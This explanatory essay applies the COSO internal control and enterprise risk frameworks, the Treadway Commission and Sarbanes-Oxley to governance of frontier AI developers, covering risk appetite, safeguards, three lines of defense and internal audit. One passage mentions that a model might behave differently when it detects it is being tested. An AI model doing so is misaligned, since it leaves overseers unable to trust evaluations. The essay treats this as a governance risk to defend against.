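# The Treadway Commission and the COSO frameworks as a template for AI risk governance

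## From the Treadway Commission to Sarbanes-Oxley

The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO) is a private committee of five American accounting and auditing bodies. It publishes frameworks for internal control, the process a company's board, managers and staff run to get reasonable assurance that the company will meet its objectives. COSO has no legal authority, but most American public companies use its internal control framework, first published in 1992, to assess their own controls each year. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires this assessment, and the regulator accepts COSO's criteria for it. Two later frameworks, from 2004 and 2017, cover enterprise risk management, in which a company manages all of its risks together as part of setting and carrying out its strategy. Some writers on the governance of artificial intelligence now treat COSO's work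 as a template, though much of its shape comes from its origins in concern about accounting fraud.

### Accounting fraud and the 1977 law

The National Commission on Fraudulent Financial Reporting (1987), better known as the Treadway Commission after its chairman, defined fraudulent financial reporting as "intentional or reckless conduct" that leaves a company's financial statements materially misleading. The definition covers inventing sales and falsifying the tags used to count stock. It does not cover honest mistakes, nor does it cover ordinary embezzlement, since an employee can steal from a company whose published accounts are still broadly right.

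The commissioners sketched how an ordinary company comes to commit fraud. A chief executive under pressure to keep sales growing has the shipping department work longer hours just before the quarter ends, which is legal. Then he delays recording returned goods. Finally he books revenue on goods that have only been moved to a public warehouse. Most of the frauds the commissioners studied grew out of a series of responses to business trouble, each a bit more questionable than the last, rather than from an initial decision to falsify the accounts.

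Congress had first written internal accounting controls into federal law in 1977, and for a different reason: bribery. The history appears in the SEC's *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2003), a rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that oversees what public companies disclose. From 1973 the Watergate special prosecutor's work exposed companies that had used corporate money for illegal political contributions. The SEC investigated, found that undisclosed payments at home and abroad were widespread, and in 1976 recommended a law on the accuracy of company books. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act followed a year later. Besides its ban on bribing foreign officials, it requires public companies to maintain accounting controls that give reasonable assurance of four things:

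- Transactions have management's authorization.
- The books record transactions well enough for the company to prepare its financial statements and account for its assets.
- Nobody gets at the assets without management's authorization.
- Someone compares the recorded assets with the real ones at reasonable intervals and acts on any difference.

The logic is that bribes usually come out of a hidden fund, which is hard to keep when the books have to match the cash.

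"Reasonable assurance" means a high level of confidence, but not certainty. Congress later explained it as the level of assurance that sensible officials would want when managing their own business. The standard lets a company stop checking at some point, even if checking every payment a third time would make it slightly more certain.

Outside auditors also had reason to care about controls. They had long since moved from checking transactions in detail to testing samples, and an auditor can learn little from a sample if the system that produced the records is unreliable. Several failures between 1982 and 1985 made auditors' reliance on controls look misplaced. Penn Square Bank in Oklahoma collapsed in July 1982, a few months after its auditor had given it a clean opinion. ESM Government Securities, a Florida dealer, failed in March 1985, and it emerged that the partner in charge of its audit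 had taken money from ESM while approving false accounts. A House subcommittee under Representative John Dingell had opened hearings that February on whether auditors and the SEC were doing their jobs.

### The commission and its sponsors

Five professional bodies set up and paid for the Treadway Commission in 1985. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants represented outside auditors, the American Accounting Association represented academics, and the Financial Executives Institute represented corporate finance chiefs. Members of the other two, the Institute of Internal Auditors and the National Association of Accountants, mostly worked inside companies. The commission had six members and was formally independent of its sponsors. Its chairman, James C. Treadway Jr., was a former SEC commissioner who had moved to the brokerage Paine Webber.

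A private inquiry suited the sponsors. Congress was asking whether it could trust the profession to police itself, and in 1986 Representative Ron Wyden introduced a bill that would have made auditors report suspected fraud to the government. The sponsors' members would have carried much of the burden of any new statute. Their own inquiry let them propose remedies before Congress did and draw on people who knew how companies actually keep their books.

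The outcome fits that reading. Fewer than a third of the commission's 49 recommendations needed regulation or legislation, and the commissioners warned that the alternatives meant "greater regulatory intrusion" with no evidence of better results. They also considered whether auditors needed a statutory self-regulatory body and decided they did not, provided that every firm auditing public companies had to join a peer-review organization and the SEC punished firms that failed to fix their faults. Congress created a statutory overseer anyway in 2002. The commission did consult outsiders, though. Its sponsors sent out over 40,000 copies of the draft and received more than 200 letters, and the commission appeared twice before Dingell's subcommittee.

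### The October 1987 report

The commissioners tried to measure how common fraudulent reporting was but gave up. SEC proceedings against companies from 1981 to 1986 came to well under 1 percent of the financial reports filed in those years, but that figure leaves out every fraud the SEC missed or lacked the evidence to pursue. Other figures were much higher. The chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, thought management fraud had contributed to a third of bank failures. In a study of bankruptcies done for the commission, one in ten cases involved both fraudulent reporting and a lawsuit against the auditor.

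So the commissioners argued instead that a single fraud can do wide damage, that the pressures behind the known cases exist to some extent in every company, and that practical steps could reduce the risk. These were reasonable grounds for acting, but they provided no baseline for judging later how much the remedies had helped.

The Treadway Commission reviewed 119 SEC enforcement actions against public companies or people associated with them, and 42 against auditors. In a large majority of the cases it studied, the fraud was committed by top management, meaning the chief executive, the president or the chief financial officer. (COSO's later fraud studies found much the same.) The commission therefore put responsibility for reliable reporting on top management first and called the outside auditor's role "crucial, but secondary."

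The people most responsible for controls are also the best placed to bypass them, a persistent problem that auditors call management override.

Four of the recommendations matter most for what came later. The first concerned the tone at the top, meaning the example and expectations that senior managers set. The commissioners considered it "the most important factor contributing to the integrity of the financial reporting process," and thought even impressive written rules would do little under lax management. The second was that every public company should have an audit committee, the part of the board that oversees financial reporting, made up entirely of independent directors. The third was that the annual report should include a statement in which management accepts responsibility for the accounts and gives its opinion on whether internal controls are effective.

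In its fourth recommendation, the commission asked its five sponsors to produce common guidance on internal control, because accountants, managers and regulators meant different things by the term. This was the recommendation that led to COSO's framework.

The commissioners did not oversell any of this. Even with all 49 recommendations in force, they wrote, fraud would not disappear.

### The 1992 framework

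COSO published *Internal Control—Integrated Framework* in 1992. It defined internal control as a process "designed to provide reasonable assurance regarding the achievement of objectives" and carried out by a company's board, managers and other staff. The objectives concern effective and efficient operations, reliable financial reporting, and compliance with laws and regulations.

A company might require a second person to approve any payment to a supplier above $10,000. The rule serves operations if it stops the company from paying twice, or for goods that never arrived. It serves financial reporting if the approver also checks that the cost is recorded in the right account and quarter. It serves compliance if the approver would catch a "consulting fee" that is really a bribe.

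The framework divides internal control into five components, and the same rule needs all of them:

- The control environment is roughly what Treadway called the tone at the top, together with the company's structure and the competence of its people. If the finance director habitually tells clerks to pay now and get the approval later, the rule is worthless.
- Risk assessment is working out what could go wrong. Someone has to ask whether a clerk could invent a supplier, or split a $15,000 invoice into two smaller ones to stay under the limit.
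- Control activities are the checks themselves: the second approval, and perhaps software that refuses to release the money without it.
- Information and communication means that the approver sees the order and the delivery note along with the invoice, and that a clerk who notices something odd knows whom to tell.
- Monitoring is checking that the rest still works, for instance by pulling fifty payments every quarter and looking for the second approval on each.

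Even with all five components in place, the clerk and the approver could collude, or the finance director could pressure them both. The framework therefore defines internal control as providing only reasonable assurance. It also leaves many decisions to the company, such as whether to set the limit at $10,000 and whether fifty payments is enough.

COSO revised the framework in 2013. It kept the five components and spelled out 17 principles beneath them, all of which should be present and working for a company to call its controls effective. Under one principle, a company considers the potential for fraud when it assesses its risks. Another covers general controls over technology. The revision also extended the reporting objective beyond financial statements to other kinds of reports.

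### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

A 1991 law required large banks to report on their controls, but companies outside banking could adopt or ignore COSO's framework in the 1990s. Enron, an energy trader, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, after revelations that it had used partnerships run by its chief financial officer to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Enron's code of conduct restricted such conflicts of interest, but its board had waived the code for him. WorldCom, a telephone company, filed for bankruptcy in July 2002. It had recorded billions of dollars of ordinary running costs as long-term assets, which turned losses into profits. Both companies had audit committees, and Arthur Andersen had audited both.

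Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that same month. The Act required much of what Treadway had recommended, including independent audit committees at listed companies. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for auditors of public companies and inspects their work. Three of the Act's provisions deal directly with controls.

Section 302 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to personally certify every annual and quarterly report. They vouch for the accounts as far as they know, accept responsibility for the company's controls, and confirm that they have told the auditors and the audit committee about serious deficiencies and about any fraud involving management. Section 404(a) requires management to assess each year whether the company's internal control over financial reporting is effective, and to publish its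 conclusion. Section 404(b) requires the outside auditor to attest to that assessment in a signed opinion.

### What the SEC accepted and what it left out

The statute required an annual assessment of whether internal controls were effective but supplied no test for effectiveness. The SEC first proposed taking its definition of internal control from an auditing standard. Several commenters objected that the standard was meant to help auditors plan their work and did not help managers judge whether their controls were good enough. In the final rule, the SEC required management to use a "suitable, recognized control framework" from a body that had followed due process, including wide public comment. A suitable framework must be free from bias, allow reasonably consistent measurement, include every factor that would change the conclusion, and be relevant to financial reporting.

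The SEC found that COSO's framework met the test but did not require companies to use it. It named a Canadian and a British guide as suitable alternatives and left room for new American ones. In practice COSO's framework became the standard choice, so a privately written, legally optional framework now supplies the criteria for a statutory duty.

The rule also bars management from calling the company's controls effective if it has found even one material weakness. In 2003 a material weakness meant a flaw that left more than a relatively low risk of a material misstatement going undetected. Since 2007 it has meant a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement in time. A misstatement is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would care about it.

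A company can have a material weakness before anything has gone wrong. If one clerk can both create a supplier and pay it without anyone checking, and the sums are large enough, the weakness exists even if the clerk is honest. Management must test for such gaps and keep the evidence. The SEC warned that asking people whether a control works is not usually enough on its own.

The SEC limited the duty to controls over financial reporting, including those that protect assets from theft or misuse large enough to affect the accounts. This left out COSO's operations objective and nearly all of its compliance objective. A few commenters wanted the definition to include enterprise risk management and corporate governance. The SEC agreed that these were important but declined, reasoning that Section 404 was about financial reporting, that even the narrow definition would be expensive to comply with,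 and that auditors had not traditionally tested controls outside financial reporting.

Sarbanes-Oxley is a limited precedent for regulating AI risk because it backed only one of COSO's three objectives. It has never required companies in general to have an auditor vouch for how they manage their other risks.

### The duties in 2026

Sections 302 and 404(a) still apply to public companies of every size, but Congress and the SEC have exempted more and more companies from Section 404(b). The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) describes these exemptions. In 2010 Congress exempted the smallest companies, in effect those with a public float (the market value of shares in outside hands) below $75 million. In 2012 it exempted most newly listed companies for up to five years. In 2020 the SEC exempted companies with less than $100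 million in annual revenue and a float under $700 million. Fewer than half of public companies now need the auditor's attestation.

On May 19, 2026, the SEC proposed exempting many more companies. Only companies that had a float of at least $2 billion for two consecutive years and had reported publicly for at least five years would still need an attestation. The SEC's *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026) reports that 80.8 percent of public companies would be exempt. Protiviti (2026), a consultancy, estimated that about 1,600 companies would be newly exempt.

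The SEC's best argument is that the companies still covered account for 93.5 percent of the total public float, so most of investors' money would stay in companies whose auditors check the controls. It also points to the fixed costs of compliance, which weigh more on small firms. The SEC concedes that an auditor may find a material weakness that management missed, but considers the savings worth the loss of assurance. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, replied that the proposal would turn what Congress designed as a temporary on-ramp into the permanent default, and doubted that the SEC has the authority to do it. The Treadway commissioners might also have had doubts about the proposal, because they thought smaller, newly public companies could carry a disproportionate risk of fraud. Umesh (2026), in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*,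 relayed a Financial Times report that accounting firms were trying to protect more than $400 million in fees. The proposal was still pending in late October.

The rules for auditors are also changing. *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that on November 2 the SEC gave final approval to the PCAOB's new standard on how audit firms control the quality of their own work. The standard takes effect on December 15.

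### Who borrows from COSO now

Two groups now look to COSO for help with AI. The first is companies that use AI. If a retailer lets a language model match invoices to orders and release payments, the model becomes part of the company's internal control over financial reporting, and management has to test it like any other control. For these companies, using COSO mostly means extending paperwork they already have. The second group is the researchers and policy writers who design governance for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. They want to use COSO's general method to keep a company from causing serious harm to people outside it. They borrow mainly from the part of COSO's work that the SEC chose not to make compulsory, and they have no settled equivalent of accounting principles for deciding what counts as a material error. Even the compulsory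 part might apply to these developers late. Under the SEC's proposal, a developer that went public would have five years before an outside auditor had to attest to its financial controls, however large it was.

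## Deciding how much risk to accept

COSO began its second framework in 2001 and hired PricewaterhouseCoopers to write it. By the time it came out in September 2004, the Enron and WorldCom scandals had created interest in it, though the SEC had already declined to extend its own rule to the broader subject it covered. The 1992 framework mostly takes a company's objectives as given and provides a way to judge whether the controls are good enough. The 2004 framework starts earlier, with the decision about how much risk the company should take. An AI developer makes much the same decision when it decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

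### The 2004 framework

COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2004) defines enterprise risk management as a process that a company's board, managers and staff carry out when they set strategy and throughout the business. They identify events that could affect the company and manage risk "to be within its risk appetite," to provide reasonable assurance that the company will meet its objectives. Of the four kinds of objective, operations, reporting and compliance come from COSO's 1992 framework. COSO added strategic objectives, which are high-level goals that support the company's mission.

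How much assurance risk management can give depends on the kind of objective. A company controls its own reporting and legal compliance, so COSO thinks good risk management can give reasonable assurance of achieving both. Strategic and operational objectives also depend on outside events, so a board can expect at most to learn in good time how much progress the company is making toward them. Stopping strangers from misusing an AI model looks more like the second case, so even a developer that followed COSO perfectly might have reasonable assurance only of knowing how well it was preventing misuse.

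The framework has eight components. Four (internal environment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring) closely follow the 1992 version. The other four in effect split the old "risk assessment" component into objective setting, event identification, risk assessment and risk response. Suppose a chemical company wants to build a plant beside a river. It sets a production target, notices that a flood could stop production, estimates how likely and how bad a flood would be, and picks a response. It can avoid the risk by building on a hill, reduce it with a flood wall, share it by buying insurance, or accept it.

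COSO drew the framework as a cube, with the four kinds of objective on one face, the eight components on another, and four levels of the company, from the whole entity down to a subsidiary, on the third. That makes 128 small blocks, which may help explain why some companies treated the framework as a form to fill in.

To call its risk management effective, a company needs all eight components working, no material weaknesses, and risk within its appetite. The company chooses its own appetite, so the more risk it is willing to accept, the easier the last condition is to meet.

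### The 2017 update

COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017) replaced the eight components with five: governance and culture; strategy and objective-setting; performance; review and revision; and information, communication and reporting. The five components contain 20 principles, including one on defining risk appetite and another on developing a portfolio view. COSO also replaced the cube diagram with a helix. Financial Executives International's *COSO From Cube to Helix* describes the change as a move from preserving value to helping create it. COSO also insisted that enterprise risk management was not a department or a checklist, presumably because many companies had treated it that way.

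The more important change is that COSO wanted boards to ask whether a strategy fits the company's mission and values, and what risks come with choosing it over the alternatives. Companies often ask only what could derail a strategy they have already chosen. COSO asserted that "the most significant causes of value destruction" lie in the two areas it added, though its summary gives no data for this.

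Probably the most useful idea in the 2017 update for AI is that a company's strategy can conflict with its mission. A developer's stated mission might be to make AI safe for everyone, while its strategy is to release stronger models before its rivals do. It could meet every release date and still fail at its mission, and a list of threats to the release schedule would never reveal the problem. The obvious weakness of this idea is that the company writes its own mission statement and can make it vague.

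### Appetite, tolerance and the portfolio view

NC State's *Understanding and Communicating Risk Appetite* quotes COSO's definition of risk appetite, which is broadly how much risk an organization will accept in trying to create value. Management usually proposes it and the board agrees to it. Risk tolerance is a narrower term for the acceptable variation around a single objective. The chemical company's risk appetite might allow for losing a year's profit but not for a fatal accident, while its tolerance on its production target might be 5 percent either way. Writers on AI often use "tolerance" for the maximum level of a particular risk, which is closer to COSO's appetite.

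Inherent risk is the risk before safeguards, and residual risk is what remains after them. If a river would flood a plant once in 50 years, and a wall reduces that to once in 500, the inherent risk is one flood in 50 years and the residual risk is one in 500. The residual figure is less certain because it also depends on how well the wall works.

The portfolio view means looking at all of the company's residual risks together. Two plants on the same river are more likely to flood on the same night than two plants on different rivers. *From Guidance to Action* (Luttenton, Samp and Stone, 2026), COSO's latest guidance on enterprise risk management, also warns about "medium risks" that no single team worries about but that add up to a serious exposure across the company.

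### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. A developer's board decides to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a catastrophic misuse event, such as someone using one of its models to help carry out a mass-casualty attack. The company has three products. Without safeguards, each carries a yearly risk of 10 in 10,000. Safeguards cut this by 96 percent, to 0.4 in 10,000. Managers have set a limit of 0.5 in 10,000 per product, so each product passes its review.

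The three together come to 1.2 in 10,000, which is over the board's limit. (Adding the risks is accurate enough when they are this small, provided the products create separate opportunities for misuse. If the same attackers would simply switch from one product to another, the total is lower.)

| Yearly risk, in chances per 10,000 | Each product | All three | Board's appetite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 10 | 30 | 1 |
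| Safeguards cut risk by 96% | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Safeguards cut risk by 90% | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One shared safeguard fails everywhere | 10 | 30 | 1 |

Nobody broke a rule. The per-product limit was wrong from the start, since three products at 0.5 each would add up to 1.5.

The total is also very sensitive to how well the safeguards work. To bring it down to 1 in 10,000, they would have to remove about 96.7 percent of the risk instead of 96. If they remove only 90 percent, which might still look impressive in testing, the total is three times the appetite.

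The last row assumes that all three products rely on the same safeguard, perhaps one filter that blocks dangerous requests. If someone finds a way around it, all three return to their inherent risk at the same time. Even a small chance of this matters. Suppose the developer improves the filter until the total is 0.9, which is within the appetite, but there is a 1 percent chance that the filter fails for the whole year. The overall risk is then 99 percent of 0.9 plus 1 percent of 30, or about 1.2, which is over the company's limit again. Reviewing each product separately would miss this risk because it comes from the filter they share.

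The example sets a hard numerical ceiling, which is stricter than COSO's approach and comes more from safety engineering. The 2017 COSO framework, in a passage that Luttenton and colleagues quote, describes risk appetite as guiding decisions "rather than specifying a limit."

### What writers on AI have borrowed

COSO published its own paper on AI, *Realize the Full Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Calagna, Cassidy and Park, 2021), which was written at the accounting firm Deloitte. The paper goes through all 20 principles, mainly for companies that use AI in their business. Calagna, Cassidy and Park recommend that a company decide how much AI risk it will accept, partly by comparing itself with its industry peers. It should then set indicators and tolerance levels while it is still developing an algorithm, check the residual risk against its appetite, and give the board a portfolio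 view of all its AI projects. That last step is hard without a list of the projects, and only about 34 percent of the AI adopters in a Deloitte survey kept a formal one.

The paper lists five responses to risk: the four from 2004 and one that COSO added in its 2017 framework. The added response is to "pursue" a risk, which means taking on more of it to improve performance while staying within acceptable bounds. Calagna and colleagues also observe that 56 percent of adopters were slowing down because of the risks, and suggest that managing the risks better may be wiser than "tapping the brakes." This advice is reasonable for an insurer automating its underwriting, but it would be odd for a developer that did not know whether its next model was safe.

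In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) write for AI developers. Their framework starts with a risk tolerance, preferably stated as a yearly probability of a given amount of harm. Where the harm is hard to quantify, they would limit the probability of a described scenario, such as at most a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

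The developer then translates the tolerance into paired thresholds, one for a key risk indicator and one for a key control indicator. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for the danger, usually what the model can do. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. In the paper's hypothetical example, if a model scores 60 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the developer must reach a particular level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent. If it can't, it must pause development until it can.

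Campos and colleagues also treat the tolerance as a budget. A developer that wants to concentrate on coding can allocate more of it to the risk of cyberattacks, but must then allocate less to other risks. This would have prevented the mistake in the invented example, because the managers would have had to divide 1 in 10,000 among three products instead of giving each one 0.5 in 10,000.

Most of this comes from sources other than COSO, though it closely resembles COSO. Campos and colleagues cite COSO's 2017 framework for making named senior managers responsible for particular risks, having a senior committee for risk decisions, and having a way to escalate urgent ones, all of which concern who decides. On how much risk is acceptable, they cite nuclear and aviation regulators. Their definition of risk identification comes from IEC/ISO 31010, an international standard on assessment techniques.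 They ask developers to record inherent and residual risk, which COSO also calls for, but they don't credit COSO. They don't cite ISO 31000, the best-known general standard for risk management.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) takes its vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), but departs from ISO 31000's broad category of "risk treatment," which includes transferring or accepting a risk, much like COSO's "share" and "accept." The paper instead uses the narrower idea of risk reduction from ISO Guide 51, on the grounds that transfer and acceptance do not themselves reduce harm.

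COSO has had fairly little direct influence on ideas about how frontier developers should set a risk limit. Much of the resemblance comes from vocabulary that risk managers share across many industries.

### Harm to people outside the company

COSO's approach is flawed when the harm falls on others, as the chemical company's insurance policy shows. The company has "shared" its risk because insurance pays to rebuild the plant, but that payment doesn't help the people downstream whose houses now have solvent in them.

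COSO's frameworks are about value to the organization. The 2004 text starts from the premise that every entity "exists to provide value for its stakeholders," and it defines risk appetite by what the organization will accept. Calagna and colleagues mention harm to people and wider stresses on society, but the consequences they list for AI risks are reputational damage, lost shareholder value, fines and lawsuits. If an AI model helps someone start an epidemic, most of the victims will have had no say in how much risk the developer chose to accept.

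Harm to outsiders also hurts the company, because victims sue, regulators impose fines and customers leave. Even a board that cares only about the company therefore has a fairly strong reason to prevent ordinary harms. That reason is much weaker for enormous harms, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the company's own expected loss is at most $10 million. A board that looked only at the company's value would turn down a safeguard that cost $20 million a year and removed the risk entirely.

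A better reply is that a developer can include outsiders' safety in its mission, so that a strategy that endangers them would count as misaligned under COSO's 2017 update. But the people who profit from the risk would still decide how much of it to accept.

Campos and colleagues think regulators, rather than developers, should set the risk tolerance for AI through a democratic process. They define risk tolerance as the total risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. Their example is aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration requires catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Until regulators set a tolerance for AI, they say, developers should set and document their own, consult the public, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. They report that in early 2025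 no developer had explicitly set such a tolerance. Even the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI leaves developers to define their own criteria for acceptable risk.

A ceiling imposed by a regulator answers the objection about consent, at least in principle. It also accounts for the risk from other companies, which a company's portfolio view leaves out. If ten developers each accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, the public faces a chance of roughly 1 in 1,000. But such a ceiling is no longer a risk appetite in COSO's sense. The part of COSO that remains is the practice of comparing a company's total residual risk with a limit written down beforehand.

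### Whether anyone can estimate or enforce the number

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, attacked the whole approach after the financial crisis. In *The risk management of nothing* (2009), he argued that the security enterprise risk management provides is limited at best and "at worst it is illusory." Eight to Late's *The illusion of enterprise risk management* (2012) summarizes his argument and quotes it at length.

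Power thought it simplistic to give an organization a single risk appetite, as if it were a thermostat with one setting. Salespeople and auditors want different amounts of risk, and so do banks and their regulators. He wanted companies to treat appetite as a continuing argument among these groups. He also thought that COSO's accounting origins lead companies to favor detailed controls and paper trails, which are reassuring but take time that people could spend imagining what else might go wrong. Finally, he thought the approach leaves out the connections between organizations, since each company manages its own risks as though the others did not exist.

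This objection is perhaps more serious for frontier AI, because nobody has much data. In the invented example, suppose the board believes the risk of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 a year, but the true risk is 30 in 10,000. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 97 percent at the true risk and 99.9 percent at the board's estimate, so the board would learn almost nothing from a safe decade about whether its estimate was right.

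Numerical limits can work in aviation, where engineers can test parts and count failures over millions of flights. AI developers lack that kind of record, and the closest equivalent is to measure things that happen more often than serious harm. Campos and colleagues suggest counting how often users get around a model's safeguards each month, and asking experts to estimate how much a given capability would help an attacker. They concede that current methods cannot rigorously show that such thresholds keep risk below the tolerance. But a developer that sets no number still accepts some level of risk without disclosing it, and writing down even a shaky estimate would give critics something to check.

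A risk appetite also has to be enforced. In Calagna and colleagues' version, a company may accept a risk outside its appetite if the board or a similar body approves. COSO has always acknowledged that managers can override the rest of the system too.

COSO's own research suggests that many companies state their risk appetite too vaguely for it to be breached. Luttenton and colleagues surveyed and interviewed risk managers and found that 98 percent of respondents wanted risk management to play a bigger part in strategy, but only 7 percent of programs were fully integrated into strategic decisions. In 54 percent of cases, people inside the company most commonly saw the program as a compliance or assurance function. Only 20 percent of respondents reported that leaders felt very safe speaking candidly. Where leaders don't feel safe, according to the guidance, managers negotiate a risk's score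 until it moves out of the red corner of the chart, without reducing the risk itself. Power described something similar 17 years earlier.

Their remedy is to attach a trigger and an action to every boundary. A bank moving into riskier lending, for example, decides what losses it will accept for the return, tracks early missed payments, and tightens its lending if there are too many. They advise treating the first thresholds as "working hypotheses" to run for a cycle and then adjust. This makes sense for a bank, because missed payments show up within months. A limit on catastrophic risk would get no such feedback, and after a year without incident people would be tempted to conclude that the limit had been too strict.

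### Evidence that it helps

Hoyt and Liebenberg (2011), in *The Value of Enterprise Risk Management*, studied publicly traded American insurers. Companies rarely disclose how good their risk management is, so the researchers searched public filings and news reports for signs that an insurer had an enterprise risk management program, such as the appointment of a chief risk officer. They compared the insurers on Tobin's Q, roughly a company's market value relative to the value of its assets. Because insurers that adopt such a program may differ from the rest, they modeled adoption and value together. By this measure, insurers with a program were worth about 20 percent more.

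That is a suspiciously large effect for a management practice, and some of it may reflect differences between the companies that the model did not account for. It also measures value to shareholders, so it is not evidence about harm to outsiders.

*The Adoption and Design of Enterprise Risk Management Practices* (Paape and Speklé, 2012) came closer to testing COSO itself. Paape and Speklé surveyed 825 organizations in the Netherlands about how they managed risk and how effective they thected their risk management to be. Organizations that assessed and reported their risks more often gave higher ratings, as did those that used quantitative methods. Using COSO's framework made no detectable difference. Paape and Speklé also found no support for COSO's recommendations on risk appetite and tolerance, which they thought implied too mechanical a view of managing risk.

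These people were judging their own organizations, and those who had worked through COSO's framework may have judged more strictly as a result. But the result gives a developer little reason to expect a written risk appetite to do much by itself. Frequent measurement has better support, and in the invented example it would also have shown the board whether its safeguards were removing 96 percent of the risk or 90 percent.

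## Assigning responsibility and designing controls

A limit on risk has little effect unless particular people have to stay within it and other people check that they have. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Who is responsible for internal controls* (2015), COSO's internal control framework does little to establish who is responsible for the duties it describes. COSO (2015) tried to address this with *Leveraging COSO Across the Three Lines of Defense*, a paper it commissioned from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), one of its five sponsors. The IIA (2020) later revised the scheme and renamed it the Three Lines Model. It remains the IIA's model, and COSO presents it only as one way an organization may look at its internal control.

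### The Three Lines Model

The first line is the people who make and sell the company's products and manage the risks that come with them. The second line is specialists in areas such as compliance or security, who help and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, a team that checks everyone else's work and reports to the board. At a bank, a loan officer decides whether to lend, and a credit risk team sets the lending rules and questions unusual loans. An internal auditor checks whether the risk team's objections ever change loan officers' decisions.

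The risk team still works for management. The IIA says that people in second-line roles are "never fully independent from management," even if they also report to the board. Internal audit has more protection because the board hires and fires its head (the chief audit executive), approves its plan and resources, and can meet that person without managers present. In return, internal auditors stay out of management decisions and do not vouch for work they were recently responsible for.

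### The three lines at an AI developer

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, assigns responsibilities within an AI company. He puts research leads and product managers in the first line, under the executive in charge of research or product. The second line is mainly a risk team under a chief risk officer, together with legal and compliance staff. The third line is internal audit.

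Schuett would rather not have a developer's existing safety team act as the second line, because such teams rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management. A team that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests would also be checking its own work if it judged whether the refusals were good enough, since that training is part of building the product.

In the earlier hypothetical example, three products each met their own risk limit but together exceeded the board's. Under the three lines model, each product manager would be responsible for one product. The chief risk officer would add up the risk from all three and notice that they depended on the same filter. An internal auditor would trace the claim that safeguards remove 96 percent of the risk to its source and check whether the test behind it was sound.

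Schuett claims three main benefits: the model could expose risks that nobody is managing, find practices that work only on paper, and give the board better information. He admits that the argument is theoretical. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors, 75 percent of those who knew the model said their organization followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether it reduces risk. The evidence for internal audit alone is somewhat better, though one of the studies he cites surveyed just 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany.

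He also reports the main criticisms. Companies tend to reward the first line for profit rather than caution. The second line comes to share the views of the people it is supposed to challenge, often knows less than they do, and sees only what they choose to show it. Each line can also assume that another is dealing with the problem. The gap in knowledge is probably worst at a frontier developer, where the people who built a new model understand it best.

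Schuett responds that companies should ask how to implement the model well rather than whether it works. This is reasonable, but without evidence on which versions work, a developer has little basis for deciding how to implement it.

### The case for internal audit

Schuett's later paper, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), concentrated on the third line. He uses "internal audit" to mean a permanent team that reports directly to the board, rather than any audit carried out by employees. The chief audit executive tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's report on the size of the risks. Directors need this second opinion because most of them work part-time and otherwise depend on what executives tell them.

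Much of Schuett's case for internal audit concerns the tests developers run for dangerous capabilities. A developer might never test for some capability, or might test in a laboratory setting that poorly reflects real use. Often the people who build the model also run the tests, and they have reasons to want a good result. A model might also behave differently because it detects the test. Internal auditors could question how the company chooses its tests, sit in on the discussion of results, and check that it follows its own safety policy. They could also take reports from whistleblowers, though Schuett notes that this is not a typical part of the job.

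He concedes three limits. Internal audit slows things down, and might have added weeks or months to the six months OpenAI spent testing and refining GPT-4 before its release. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence the auditors. The benefits also depend on the individuals involved, and few people know both AI and auditing.

When Schuett revised the paper in 2024, no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit team for this purpose. Large technology companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet had internal auditors, but Schuett thought such teams often neglected AI's risks to society.

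### What to audit, who does it, and how often

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, took up the practical questions that Schuett had left open. On what to audit, they distinguish three levels:

- Model-level audits check what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold. They get closest to the danger, but they are expensive, hold up releases, and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards.
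- System-level audits cover what surrounds the model, such as access controls, monitoring and the protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft. Ordinary IT auditors already have many of the skills.
- Governance-level audits examine who decides on a release, what they know when they decide, and who can overrule them. These are the cheapest, and the findings last longest.

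Governance audits are probably the best place for a developer to start, because outside evaluators already test models but few people check how the company makes decisions. Audits aren't enough on their own, though. Gomez and colleagues point to Equifax, a credit bureau that had risk registers and incident policies but still failed to patch a known vulnerability before its huge data breach in 2017.

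A company can staff its audit function with employees, an outside firm, or a mixture. Employees know the company and can see secret material safely, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm looks more independent, but it knows less about the company and needs access to its secrets. Gomez and colleagues favor an internal chief audit executive who brings in specialists as needed, so the most sensitive material can stay with employees.

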